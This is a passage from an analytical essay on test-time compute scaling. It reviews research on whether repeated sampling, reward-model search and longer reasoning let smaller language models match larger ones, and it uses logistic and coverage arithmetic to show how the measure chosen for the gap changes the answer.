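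Coverage also overstates every model's performance on tasks without an automatic checker. As attempts on MATH increased from 100 to 10,000, the 8B model's coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent, but the largest gain in accuracy from any method of choosing one answer was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

### A model 14 times larger

Snell and colleagues tested how well a small model could do without the answer key. They ran PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 competition problems from MATH and gave it two ways to use extra compute.

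One was search with a process reward model, a second model trained to score each step of a solution. To train it without human labels, the researchers had the base model continue from each step many times and scored the step by the share of attempts that reached the right answer. In beam search, the base model writes several possible first steps, the reward model scores them, and the base model writes several continuations of each of the highest-scoring ones. The cycle repeats until the solutions are complete or 40 rounds have passed.

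The other was revision. Asking a model to correct its work does little for its reasoning, so the researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2-S* (trained it further) on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. It could then write a long series of revisions, each based on its last few answers. Because it also turned about 38 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones, a vote or a verifier chose the final answer from the whole series.

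The best use of compute depended on how hard the question was. Snell and colleagues sorted questions into five groups by how often the base model solved them in 2,048 attempts, then picked the best settings for each group. Easy questions did best with one chain of revisions, and harder ones with a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. This approach performed as well as ordinary sampling, in which a verifier picks the best of many answers, while using up to four times less compute. That figure excludes the compute used to sort the questions, and 2,048 attempts is eight times the largest budget in the search experiments. A deployed system could reuse some of those attempts to answer the question.

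The researchers then set the small model against one with about 14 times as many parameters, which gave a single answer to each question. The comparison counts training as well as inference. A model with N parameters takes about 6·N·D operations to train on D tokens and about 2·N·D to generate D tokens. Making it M times larger multiplies both costs by M. If the small model is to use the same total, its inference compute can grow by a factor of

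M + 3·(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number in its training data. Snell and colleagues tried R = 0.16, 0.79 and 22. With M = 14, these allow the small model about 258, 63 and 16 times its normal inference compute. A model that people use lightly gets the most per question, because the saving on training is spread over fewer questions.

The small model usually won on easy and medium questions if it had a light workload. The larger model usually won on hard questions or with a heavy workload. On the hardest fifth of the questions, no method of using inference compute made much progress, no matter how much compute was available. Snell and colleagues concluded that training and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one, and that more training is the better use of compute for questions beyond the base model's abilities.

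The test was somewhat kind to the small model. The larger one had more parameters but no more training data, and a developer who increased both might have got more from the same training compute. The researchers also fine-tuned the small model specially for MATH. Still, the result is better evidence of real substitution than coverage is, because the small model's answers were chosen without the answer key. (The key did help to sort the questions by difficulty, but in the earlier experiments, sorting by the reward model's scores worked about as well.)

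### When the smaller model stops improving

In *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied which model size makes the fewest errors for a given amount of inference compute per question, without counting training compute. They fine-tuned several sizes of Pythia and two mathematics models, Llemma-7B and Llemma-34B, and tested them on GSM8K and MATH problems.

They also introduced a search method called REBASE. It generates a set number of first steps and scores each one with a process reward model. It then allocates the next round of continuations in proportion to the exponentials of those scores, so high-scoring steps get more and low-scoring ones may get none. When enough solutions are complete, it picks the answer by a vote that weights each solution by its reward model score.

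| Model and method | Solutions per question | Operations per question | Score on MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B, independent sampling | 256 | 10.0 × 10¹⁴ | 45.5% |
| Llemma-7B, REBASE | 32 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 46.8% |
| Llemma-34B, independent sampling | 64 | 12.1 × 10¹⁴ | 46.7% |
| Llemma-34B, REBASE | 32 | 7.1 × 10¹⁴ | 49.2% |

With REBASE, the better search method, the 7B model matched the score the 34B model got with sampling, using about an eighth of the compute. But the 34B model leads again if it also uses REBASE.

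The small models also stopped improving first. At low budgets, many samples from a small Pythia model beat a few from a large one. As the budget grew, the small model's error rate levelled off and the larger models overtook it. Wu and colleagues fitted a line to the best model size N at each inference budget C:

log₁₀(C) = 1.19·log₁₀(N) + 2.03

According to this equation, a budget ten times larger calls for a model about seven times larger. Sampling from small models is therefore a good strategy at small budgets, but its advantage shrinks as the budget grows. The researchers thought that few real uses would reach the point where the larger model did better. In their comparison of the two Llemma models, the 7B model led until it had written 128 solutions, or roughly 36,000 tokens. Agents now use millions of tokens, though on a different kind of work.

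Wu and colleagues also proved that the accuracy of voting levels off as the number of samples grows, because the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, more votes only make the wrong result more certain. Weighting the votes with a good reward model raises the limit on accuracy but does not remove it.

The compute figures appear to leave out the reward model, which matters for the size comparison. One Llemma-34B reward model scored the solutions in every experiment, including those of the 7B model. But the operations in the table work out at about 280 tokens per sampled solution for both models when only the model writing the solutions is counted, which suggests that the reward model's work was not included. A 34B reward model does nearly five times as much arithmetic to read a token as the 7B model does to write it. Wu and colleagues report that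 the 7B model needed about half the compute of the 34B model for similar accuracy. With the reward model included, it would need roughly one and a half times as much as the 34B model. This problem does not affect plain majority voting, which needs no reward model.

### Half a billion parameters and a much larger judge

Later work soon made stronger claims for the same methods. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute*, an attempt to reproduce such results with open models, reported that Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters could outperform the 8B and 70B versions on MATH-500, the same 500 competition problems. In February 2025, Liu, Gao and colleagues went further in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, pairing models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters with reward models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion. They tried sampling and two kinds of tree search, mostly with budgets of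 up to 256 solutions.

Their scores on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, are the clearest evidence for convergence:

| Parameters | One answer | Majority vote | Best method with a reward model | Gain over one answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% | 44.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 54.4% | 68.4% | 85.6% | 31.2 |
| 3 billion | 64.0% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 23.6 |
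| 7 billion | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% | 14.2 |
| 14 billion | 80.2% | 85.6% | 91.0% | 10.8 |
| 32 billion | 82.4% | 87.0% | 90.6% | 8.2 |
| 72 billion | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 8.0 |

The gap between the smallest and largest models fell from 52 points to 15. Strong models had less room to improve, but that doesn't explain all of the narrowing, because the gap also halved in log-odds. The smallest model reached 76.4 per cent, passing GPT-4o, which scored 74.6 per cent with one answer.

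The 0.5B model relied on a reward model to select its answers. Liu and colleagues do not name the reward model behind that particular score, but it was very probably Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, to which they elsewhere attribute the table's 91.0 per cent for the 7B model. That reward model has 72 billion parameters, 144 times as many as the 0.5B model, and Alibaba built it from a model specialised for mathematics. Most of the system's mathematical ability may therefore have been in the reward model. A general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size as the reward model scored 83.8 per cent with a single answer, so anyone with the hardware to run the reward model could have done better by using the general-purpose model on its own.

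The reward model's compute also affects the claim that small models need less compute. Liu and colleagues calculate that a 3B Llama model used 3.07 × 10¹⁷ operations at inference to beat the 405B Llama model, which used 4.25 × 10¹⁷. Their breakdown has no entry for the reward model. If the total leaves it out, even a 7B reward model that processed every token once would raise the small system's total to about 10¹⁸, more than twice that of the 405B model. Training the 405B model would still take more than 200 times as much compute as training the small one.

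The gains don't require a large reward model, though. With a 7B reward model, the 7B Qwen model scored 88.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 76.8 per cent when it gave a single answer and 91.0 per cent with the 72B reward model. Anyone can download both reward models, so a developer with little money for training could use them. They are less dependable than a proof checker, and some of the reward models Liu and colleagues tried did worse than a majority vote. Kuang, Wang and colleagues also note this problem in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*.

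The results were weaker on AIME24, a harder competition with only 30 problems. The 0.5B model scored 10.0 per cent and GPT-4o 9.3, or about three problems each. The 1B Llama model in the paper's title beat the 405B model on MATH-500 by 72.2 to 71.4 per cent, with a budget of 512 solutions, but lost on AIME24 by 10.0 to 23.3. The 3B Llama model beat the 405B model on both tests, but by only two problems on AIME24.

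Training made a larger difference there than search did. The 7B Qwen model reached 36.7 per cent on AIME24 with the 72B judge. A 7B Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its much larger R1 model scored 63.3 per cent with one answer. Adding search raised that to 83.3 per cent, slightly above the single-answer scores of o1 and R1. Liu and colleagues concluded that search and sampling help more on simple tasks than on complex ones. The 83.3 per cent is probably their most important result for the catch-up argument, because it shows a small model performing near the frontier of early 2025 on hard problems, though only after learning from a frontier model.

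### Smaller models trained for longer

These studies are about how to use models that have already been trained. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho et al., 2026) examines which model a developer should train if users will sample from it many times.

The usual rule, known as Chinchilla after a 2022 model, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. It gives the best single answers for a given training budget and ignores the cost of using the model. Roberts and colleagues add the number of attempts, k, to the Chinchilla equation for a model's error:

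L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the error that would remain with unlimited resources. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from experiments. Training and inference each have a fixed compute budget. Training uses about 6·N·D, and inference uses about 2·N·k for each token of output. A smaller model makes the A term worse, but it leaves room in the two budgets for more training data and more attempts, which improve the B and G terms. When the model will be sampled repeatedly, the best size is much smaller than the Chinchilla rule gives, with far more data per parameter. A second approach, which predicts pass@k directly, gives even smaller models.

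To test the prediction, Roberts and colleagues trained 21 small models on much more data than usual and compared them with 85 existing ones. At the same training and inference budgets, the best of the new models beat the best conventional one on all eight tasks. On a set of simple reasoning questions, a model with 37 million parameters scored 57.9 per cent and one with 901 million scored 18.4 per cent. The smaller model was trained on about 115 billion tokens, over 3,000 per parameter, and each of its attempts used about a twenty-fourth as much compute as one by the larger model. The new models still had an advantage after fine-tuning, though it was sometimes smaller. On a set of science questions, the new model's score was five times the conventional one's before one kind of fine-tuning, and 66.8 per cent against 57.6 per cent afterwards.

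This strengthens the case for small models more than the case for poorly funded developers. Both models in each comparison had the same training compute, so the result concerns how to divide a budget, and leading laboratories can apply it too. It does help people who rely on downloaded models, because developers already train small open-weight models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends to make them cheap to run. Llama 2 7B had nearly 300 training tokens per parameter and Gemma 7B more than 850, so such models may be better suited to repeated sampling than their size suggests.

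The evidence comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the researchers chose tasks simple enough for them. On several tasks, even the best scores were below 10 per cent before fine-tuning. The scores are pass@k, which assumes that something can recognise a correct answer. Compute is measured by counting operations, which leaves out the memory that many parallel attempts use.

The argument is weaker for long agent tasks. In the earlier example of a 1,000-step task, the stronger agent finishes 37 per cent of its runs and the weaker one about one in 23,000. The weaker agent would need more than 10,000 runs to have a 37 per cent chance of at least one success. It could compete on cost only if each run were over 10,000 times cheaper, but the 8B Llama model was only about nine times cheaper than the 70B one. If the weaker agent could save its progress and check each stage before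 going on, it would need far fewer attempts, because after a mistake it would have to repeat only one stage and not the whole run.

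## The case that gains depend on how hard the task is for the system

Most of the evidence that weaker systems catch up comes from school and competition mathematics, where small models get some answers right even without extra compute. The evidence that stronger systems pull ahead comes mostly from long agent tasks, which weaker models almost never finish. Both patterns could arise if extra compute helps a system most on tasks just within its reach, and helps little on tasks that are already easy or far too hard for it. Which systems gain more would then depend on the task.

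Difficulty in this sense depends on the system as well as the task. The same programming problem can be far too hard for a small model, borderline for a larger one and easy for the best. For any one system, the gains also vary from question to question, as Snell and colleagues found.

### A logistic model of the gap

Let p be the chance that a system solves a task with compute C, and suppose that

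ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ − b + g·ln(C)

where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and g is the number of log-odds units the system gains each time ln(C) rises by one, which is a 2.7-fold increase in compute. Differentiating gives the gain in the success rate itself:

dp/d(ln C) = g·p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at a success rate of 50 per cent and shrinks towards zero at both ends. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a success rate of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, a gain of 23 percentage points. The same addition raises 2 per cent to about 5 and 95 per cent to about 98, a gain of only about 3 points in each case.

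Now take two systems with the same g, a stronger one with success rate p and a weaker one with success rate q. Subtracting one gain from the other gives the rate at which the gap changes:

d(p − q)/d(ln C) = g·(p − q)·(1 − p − q)

The gap in percentage points therefore widens until the two success rates add up to 100 per cent, then narrows. The table shows two systems that stay two log-odds units apart.

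| Log-odds added by extra compute | Weaker system | Stronger system | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 13% | 11 |
| 1 | 5% | 29% | 24 |
| 2 | 13% | 53% | 40 |
| 3 | 29% | 75% | 46 |
| 4 | 53% | 89% | 36 |
| 5 | 75% | 96% | 21 |
| 6 | 89% | 98% | 9 |

Both systems start near the top of the table on a hard task, so the stronger one gains more as compute increases and the gap widens. The gap narrows on an easy task because they start near the bottom, where the weaker one gains more. A large enough budget turns a hard task into an easy one, so two studies of the same pair of systems could report opposite results just because one stopped at a smaller budget.

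The model assumes that g is the same for both systems, but McFadyen and colleagues found steeper curves for newer models on cyber tasks, which suggests that g can be larger for the stronger system. In Liu and colleagues' results, the gap narrowed even in log-odds, which implies a larger g for the weaker system.

In the model, log-odds also rise without limit, so any system eventually solves any task. Real curves often level off well before that, and a system that lacks a necessary fact or skill may gain nothing from thinking longer. Finally, the equation describes a single task, but a benchmark contains many, so the gap can widen on some tasks and narrow on others while the gap in overall scores changes little.

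### High and low returns in theory

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes three similar regimes. When the base model is too weak, more sampling mostly repeats its failures. When it is moderately skilled, extra compute helps a lot because the model can produce some correct lines of reasoning. When it is highly skilled, extra compute adds little because the model already solves most questions. One model can be in all three regimes, depending on the task. Zhao gives the example of a model that gains a lot on competition mathematics, is already close to its limit on simple factual questions, and is too weak for long-range planning.

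Zhao doesn't say where one regime ends and the next begins, but the arithmetic of repeated sampling gives some idea. Suppose attempts are independent and a perfect checker recognises any correct one. Going from one attempt to ten then raises the chance of solving the task most, by about 70 percentage points, when each attempt has a 23 per cent chance of success. Going from one attempt to a hundred raises it most when each attempt has about a 4.5 per cent chance. A larger budget therefore shifts the greatest benefit to harder tasks, so which tasks are "just within reach" depends on the budget.

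Zhao also gives reasons why a stronger model might have a larger g. Its attempts may be better and more varied, its partial solutions may be more useful to build on, and it may judge its own work more accurately. He adds that no general theory yet predicts when extra inference compute will produce something new rather than just more noise.

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, calculate the returns in a setting much simpler than a language model. A statistical model learns a linear rule from noisy examples. Given a new question, it draws k guesses from a bell curve, and a judge picks the guess nearest to its own estimate of the answer. If the judge knows the true rule, the average squared error for large k is

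error ≈ π·s²·exp(Δ²/s²)/k²

where s is the standard deviation of the guesses and Δ is the distance between their average and the truth. Ten times as many guesses cut the error a hundredfold, whatever the values of s and Δ.

The exponential term determines how many more guesses a weaker model needs to match a better one. A model whose guesses centre one standard deviation from the truth needs about 1.6 times as many guesses as a model centred exactly on it. A model centred four standard deviations away needs about 33 times as many as one centred three away. So a model that is nearly right can catch up with few extra guesses, while one that is far off soon needs an impractical number. This is harsher than the logistic model, where each further unit of log-odds multiplies the required compute by the same factor.

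Halder and Pehlevan also compare extra guesses with extra training data. With a perfect judge and plenty of data already, extra guesses reduce the error faster than extra data does. The advantage of guesses shrinks as the task gets harder, because extra data then helps more while extra guesses help the same amount. A harder task here means one with noisier data, which is only loosely comparable to a difficult proof or program. They tested several of their other predictions on language models, but derived this one mathematically without testing it.

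### Two models from one developer

Ruiloba Portilla tests this more directly by calculating how many points OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b each gain per tenfold increase in tokens between low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks. The scores and token counts come from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models.

On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model's gain was 5.15 times the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. The larger model still scored higher on every benchmark. It tended to gain more on benchmarks that rank as harder on Epoch AI's difficulty index, though its gains don't follow that ranking exactly.

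The logistic model predicts this pattern. The smaller model may gain more than the larger one on easy benchmarks because the larger model has less room left to improve. This is more likely than Ruiloba Portilla's suggestion that the smaller model can already score well on them without extra compute, which would explain why it gains little but not why it gains more than the larger model. Ruiloba Portilla also notes that the harder benchmarks may involve longer tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of length.

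The figure of 5.15 is uncertain. Each slope is a line through only two points, which gives no way to estimate the error, and a ratio of slopes can become very large if the smaller model's score barely changes. If all SciCode problems were equally hard and both models had the same g, the larger model would have to succeed more than five times as often as the smaller one to produce this ratio, which seems unlikely for two models from the same family. Either the larger model has a larger g on these problems, or the smaller model gained too little for the exact ratio to be meaningful.

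Ruiloba Portilla concludes at one point that inference compute substitutes for training compute most effectively on harder, longer tasks. I think the slopes show the opposite. On the harder benchmarks, the model with nine times the training compute gained more from thinking longer than the smaller model did, so inference compute was a weaker substitute for training compute on those benchmarks.

### The exchange rate across many models

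The same analysis groups a much larger set of models by their estimated training compute and the number of tokens they used, then averages the ten best scores in each group. It covers four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget.

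To reach 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace one order of magnitude of training compute, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute would need about 25 times as many tokens. The two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, and Ruiloba Portilla doesn't explain the discrepancy. Both 1.2 and 1.4 are within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of one to two orders of magnitude.

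The rate applies to one score on one benchmark and holds only over a limited range, because scores stop rising beyond a certain number of tokens. A lightly trained model can therefore use extra tokens to match a middling score but not the best ones. A plot of the combinations of training and inference compute that give the same score is roughly L-shaped. More of one can replace some of the other along the bend, but almost no amount of one makes up for a shortage of the other along the arms.

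Ruiloba Portilla also sorted models into half-year groups to look for changes over time. Later groups scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks their scores peaked at larger token counts. The slopes fell from one group to the next on AIME, as the logistic model predicts when scores approach the ceiling, but rose and fell with no steady trend on the other benchmarks. The result for Humanity's Last Exam agrees with McFadyen and colleagues' result.

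These comparisons are observational. The models that use many tokens are mostly not the same ones that use few, and they may be newer or better trained. A rising curve across groups therefore partly reflects which models are in each group, and it overstates or understates what any one model would gain from more tokens. The training compute of most closed models is also an estimate. Only the gpt-oss comparison varies effort within the same model, and it covers a single pair.

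### Thinking levels on GIM

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) measures gains in log-odds for a wider range of models. The GIM benchmark, from Meta, has 820 new problems that require several kinds of reasoning but little specialist knowledge. In one, the model is asked which building hosted a meeting described in a letter dated October 1955. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, but ZIP codes did not exist until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened.

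Five AI judges give each answer a score between 0 and 1. The researchers convert the scores to log-odds, y, and fit the equation

y = a·(θ − b) + γ + error

where θ is the ability of a model at a particular thinking level, b is the problem's difficulty, a is how sharply the problem separates strong systems from weak ones, and γ corrects for a lenient or severe judge. For a typical problem a is close to 1, so one unit of ability is worth about one unit of log-odds. The table gives the results for the ten models that Patel and colleagues report at both low and high thinking levels.

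| Model | Ability, low thinking | Ability, high thinking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.91 | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.76 | −0.02 | 0.74 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | −0.04 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.03 | 1.47 | 0.44 |
| Claude 4 Opus | −0.92 | −0.63 | 0.29 |
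| Claude 4.5 Haiku | −0.91 | −0.71 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Across all ten models, the correlation between ability at low thinking and gain from more thinking is only about 0.1. GPT-5.4 Mini gained more than the full GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained twice as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Claude 4.6 Opus, far stronger than either small model, gained the most. The gains of the two GPT-5.4 models also differ by barely more than the measurement error, which is roughly 0.1 for a difference between two gains.

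Release date predicts the gains better than ability does. All six models from 2026 gained at least 0.44, while three of the four from 2025 gained less than 0.3. This suggests that the gain depends more on how a model's developer trained it to reason than on how strong the model is, although GPT-5 is an exception and ten models is a small sample.

Like the assumed gains in the third view, the measured gains of the two GPT-5.4 models show why a gain in log-odds doesn't settle whether the gap narrows. On a typical problem, with difficulty 0, going from low to high thinking raises the expected score from about 32 to 49 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 64 to 77 per cent for GPT-5.4, so the gap shrinks from 33 points to 28. On a problem with difficulty 3, which is well within GIM's range, Mini rises from about 2 to 5 per cent and GPT-5.4 from 8 to 14, so the gap grows from 6 points to 10, even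 though Mini gained more in log-odds.

These gains are not estimates of g, because each developer defines its own "low" and "high" settings, and moving from one to the other may multiply the tokens by different amounts for different models. The gains also shrink at higher settings. GPT-5.4 gained 0.45 from low to medium, 0.17 from medium to high and 0.01 from high to the highest level. Under the logistic model, log-odds rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. GPT-5.4's log-odds did not keep rising this way, unless the last step added very few tokens.

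The kind of task matters as well as its difficulty. On average, going from low to high thinking added 0.81 on problems that involve reasoning about time and 0.72 on lateral thinking problems, compared with 0.34 on biology and 0.33 on geography. World knowledge was among the hardest of GIM's seven categories, but going from medium to high thinking helped little there. Extra compute helps mainly when a problem is hard because it needs more reasoning, rather than because the model doesn't know something. A weaker system that lacks the knowledge will stay behind even if its success rate is in the range where the logistic model predicts large gains.

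### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In the cases discussed so far, extra compute had at worst no effect, but in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which it makes models perform worse. They tested nine reasoning models from the first half of 2025, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. In one set of tests, they asked each model for different amounts of reasoning. In another, they let the model choose how much to reason, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones.

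In the simplest task, a person has an apple and an orange, and the model is asked how many fruits they have. The question also contains irrelevant statements about probability or irrelevant computer code, but the answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but when it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent with mathematical distractions and about 80 per cent with code. The model tended to notice the simple answer, then return to the distractions and try to use them.

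Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study is the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73, and Claude Opus 4 relied on it most when answering without reasoning. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

The logistic model can describe such results only with a negative g. These results matter most for tasks that a system already finds easy, where longer reasoning can't help much but can still introduce mistakes. If strong models overthink easy questions, the gap on those questions narrows because the strong models get worse.

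Longer reasoning does not consistently hurt weaker models more. When the length of reasoning was left to the model, R1's accuracy on the counting task with five mathematical distractions fell from 70 per cent for its shortest answers to 30 per cent for its longest, a much larger drop than Claude Opus 4's. But when the distractions were code and Gema and colleagues set the amount of reasoning, R1 stayed about level, Claude Opus 4 got worse and o3 improved. On the grades task, with the amount of reasoning again set and no examples given, o3-mini got worse and the larger o3 showed no clear trend, as would be expected if weaker models were hurt more, but Claude Opus 4 also got worse and Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open-weight model, improved.

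When answer length was left to vary naturally, all the models did worse on logic puzzles in their longer answers, which often contained repeated second-guessing and aimless testing of possibilities. A model may write more because it has already gone wrong, so these results don't establish that longer reasoning causes errors. The experiments that set the amount of reasoning avoid this problem, and they showed weaker and less consistent declines on the puzzles.

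Training may matter more than strength here too. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an audio model with no training in how to reason lost accuracy sharply as its reasoning got longer. After standard reinforcement learning, accuracy fluctuated with length, without clear benefit. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5 per cent. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1 per cent, reached with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. The result suggests that developers can use training to remove at least some of the harm from longer reasoning, although reasoning this short is very different from an agent run of millions of tokens.

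Overthinking also seems uncommon outside tests designed to provoke it. Gema and colleagues found that models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks as they reasoned for longer. On GIM, all ten models, including the weakest, did better with high thinking than with low.

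## How the measure of the gap and the way compute is spent change the answer

Part of the dispute would remain even if everyone accepted the same data. The evidence that weaker systems catch up comes mostly from giving them many short attempts, while the evidence that they fall behind comes mostly from one long attempt per task. The two sides also tend to measure the gap differently. Simple arithmetic shows how much these choices can change the answer for the same systems.

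### Many attempts at one task

Suppose a weaker system solves a certain task on 5 per cent of its attempts and a stronger one on 20 per cent. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so coverage is

C = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Attempts | Weaker system | Stronger system | Gap (points) | Gap (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 15 | 1.6 |
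| 3 | 14% | 49% | 35 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 37% | 87% | 50 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 64% | 99% | 35 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 92% | nearly 100% | 8 | 8.7 |

As in the logistic model, the gap in percentage points first widens, reaching about 50 at eight or nine attempts, and then almost closes. In log-odds, the gap keeps widening because the stronger system's chance of failure shrinks much faster than the weaker system's.

The compute multiple doesn't change at all. Solving the equation for k gives k = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p). Dividing the weaker system's k by the stronger one's removes C:

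ln(1 − 0.20)/ln(1 − 0.05) ≈ 4.35

The weaker system needs about 4.35 times as many attempts as the stronger one, whether the target is 30 per cent or 99.9 per cent. If each of its attempts uses a tenth as much compute, the compute multiple is 0.435, so it reaches any target with less than half the stronger system's compute. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as many tokens. This exchange rate is also a compute multiple, but it describes a whole benchmark rather than one task.

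For someone deciding whether to use a weaker system, this is the most useful of the measures, because it translates into a price. But it exists only if the weaker system sometimes succeeds. With p = 0, coverage stays at zero for any k, and the system never catches up. Testing can't fully establish that p is zero. Ten thousand failures in a row rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only success rates above about 0.03 per cent. In practice this may matter little, since a system with a success rate of 0.03 per cent would need over 700 times as many attempts as one with 20 per cent. (All of this assumes that something can pick out the correct attempt.)

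### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are like the one above, and on the other half the weaker system succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time and the stronger one 2 per cent. The gap in average coverage is then about 8 percentage points at one attempt, 33 at both nine and fifty, 41 at 150 and 18 at a thousand. The weaker system needs about seven times as many attempts as the stronger one to reach an average of 50 per cent, but about 20 times as many to reach 80 per cent. The multiple rises because by 80 per cent both systems have solved nearly all the easier tasks, so further gains come from the hard ones, where the weaker system needs about 20 times as many attempts to reach the same coverage.

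Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the general case. They started from a puzzle in the repeated-sampling results of Brown and colleagues. On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over a benchmark, coverage rises much more slowly, following

−ln(C) ≈ a·k^(−b)

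where a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues checked individual problems in two sets of data: Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, and attempts to trick various models into answering 159 harmful requests. Each problem followed its own exponential curve, as the theory predicts. The slower average came from a small number of problems with very low success rates, which stay unsolved long after the rest are finished.

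If single-attempt success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Ten attempts leave 9 per cent of the problems unsolved, and a hundred leave 1 per cent. If every problem instead had a success rate of 50 per cent, which is the same average, ten attempts would leave only 0.1 per cent unsolved. One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, lacked the slow tail. Every harmful request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, and the model's curve rose faster than the formula allows.

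The formula also shows when a whole benchmark has a constant compute multiple. If two systems have the same b, the weaker one always needs (a_weak/a_strong)^(1/b) times as many attempts. If its a is twice as large, it needs four times as many attempts when b = 0.5 and sixteen times as many when b = 0.25. This case fits Brown and colleagues' finding that models from one family had curves with about the same slope. If the two systems have different values of b, the multiple changes along the curve. The choice of tasks also affects the result. An evaluator who drops the problems that the weaker system almost never solves removes most of what would keep it from catching up.

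Because the average depends only on the single-attempt success rates, researchers can estimate the whole curve without running all the attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to those rates and calculated the rest of the curve from it. On synthetic data, this method predicted b as well as ordinary curve-fitting but used 100 to 10,000 times less compute.

### One long attempt

A long task works differently, because the steps have to succeed together. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the simplest case. Each step succeeds with probability r, the steps are independent, and the system can't repair a mistake. It then finishes a task of n steps with probability r^n, and the length at which its success rate falls to s is

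H = ln(s)/ln(r)

A system with 99 per cent success per step has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5 per cent, it has the same chance of finishing a task of 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the task length, so a difference that looks trivial on a test of single steps is large on a long task.

Now suppose an evaluator stops every run after 50 steps. Both systems then score zero on a task of 100 steps, where they would have succeeded 37 and 61 per cent of the time. On a task of 50 steps, they score 61 and 78 per cent. Because both scores are above 50 per cent, the evaluator can conclude only that each system's 50 per cent length is at least 50 steps. The results no longer show the twofold difference in length, only a difference of 17 points or less on tasks short enough to finish.

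*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes a related point about progress over time. It treats task length as an unbounded measure calculated from a bounded one, the error rate. Suppose extra compute cuts one system's error rate per step from 2 per cent to 1 and another's from 1 per cent to 0.5. The gap between their error rates halves. But the task lengths they can complete half the time go from 34 and 69 steps to 69 and 138, so the gap in length doubles. The ratio of the lengths stays at two, so the same change could count as convergence, divergence or no change, depending on the measure.

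Letting both systems restart after a failure combines the case of one long attempt with the case of repeated short ones. The table compares the systems with 99 and 99.5 per cent success per step and assumes that a run uses the same amount of compute on either system.

| Steps in the task | Weaker system, one run | Stronger system, one run | Gap (points) | Runs the weaker system needs per run of the stronger |
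|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 5 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 24 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8.2% | 7.5 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 0.7 | 155 |

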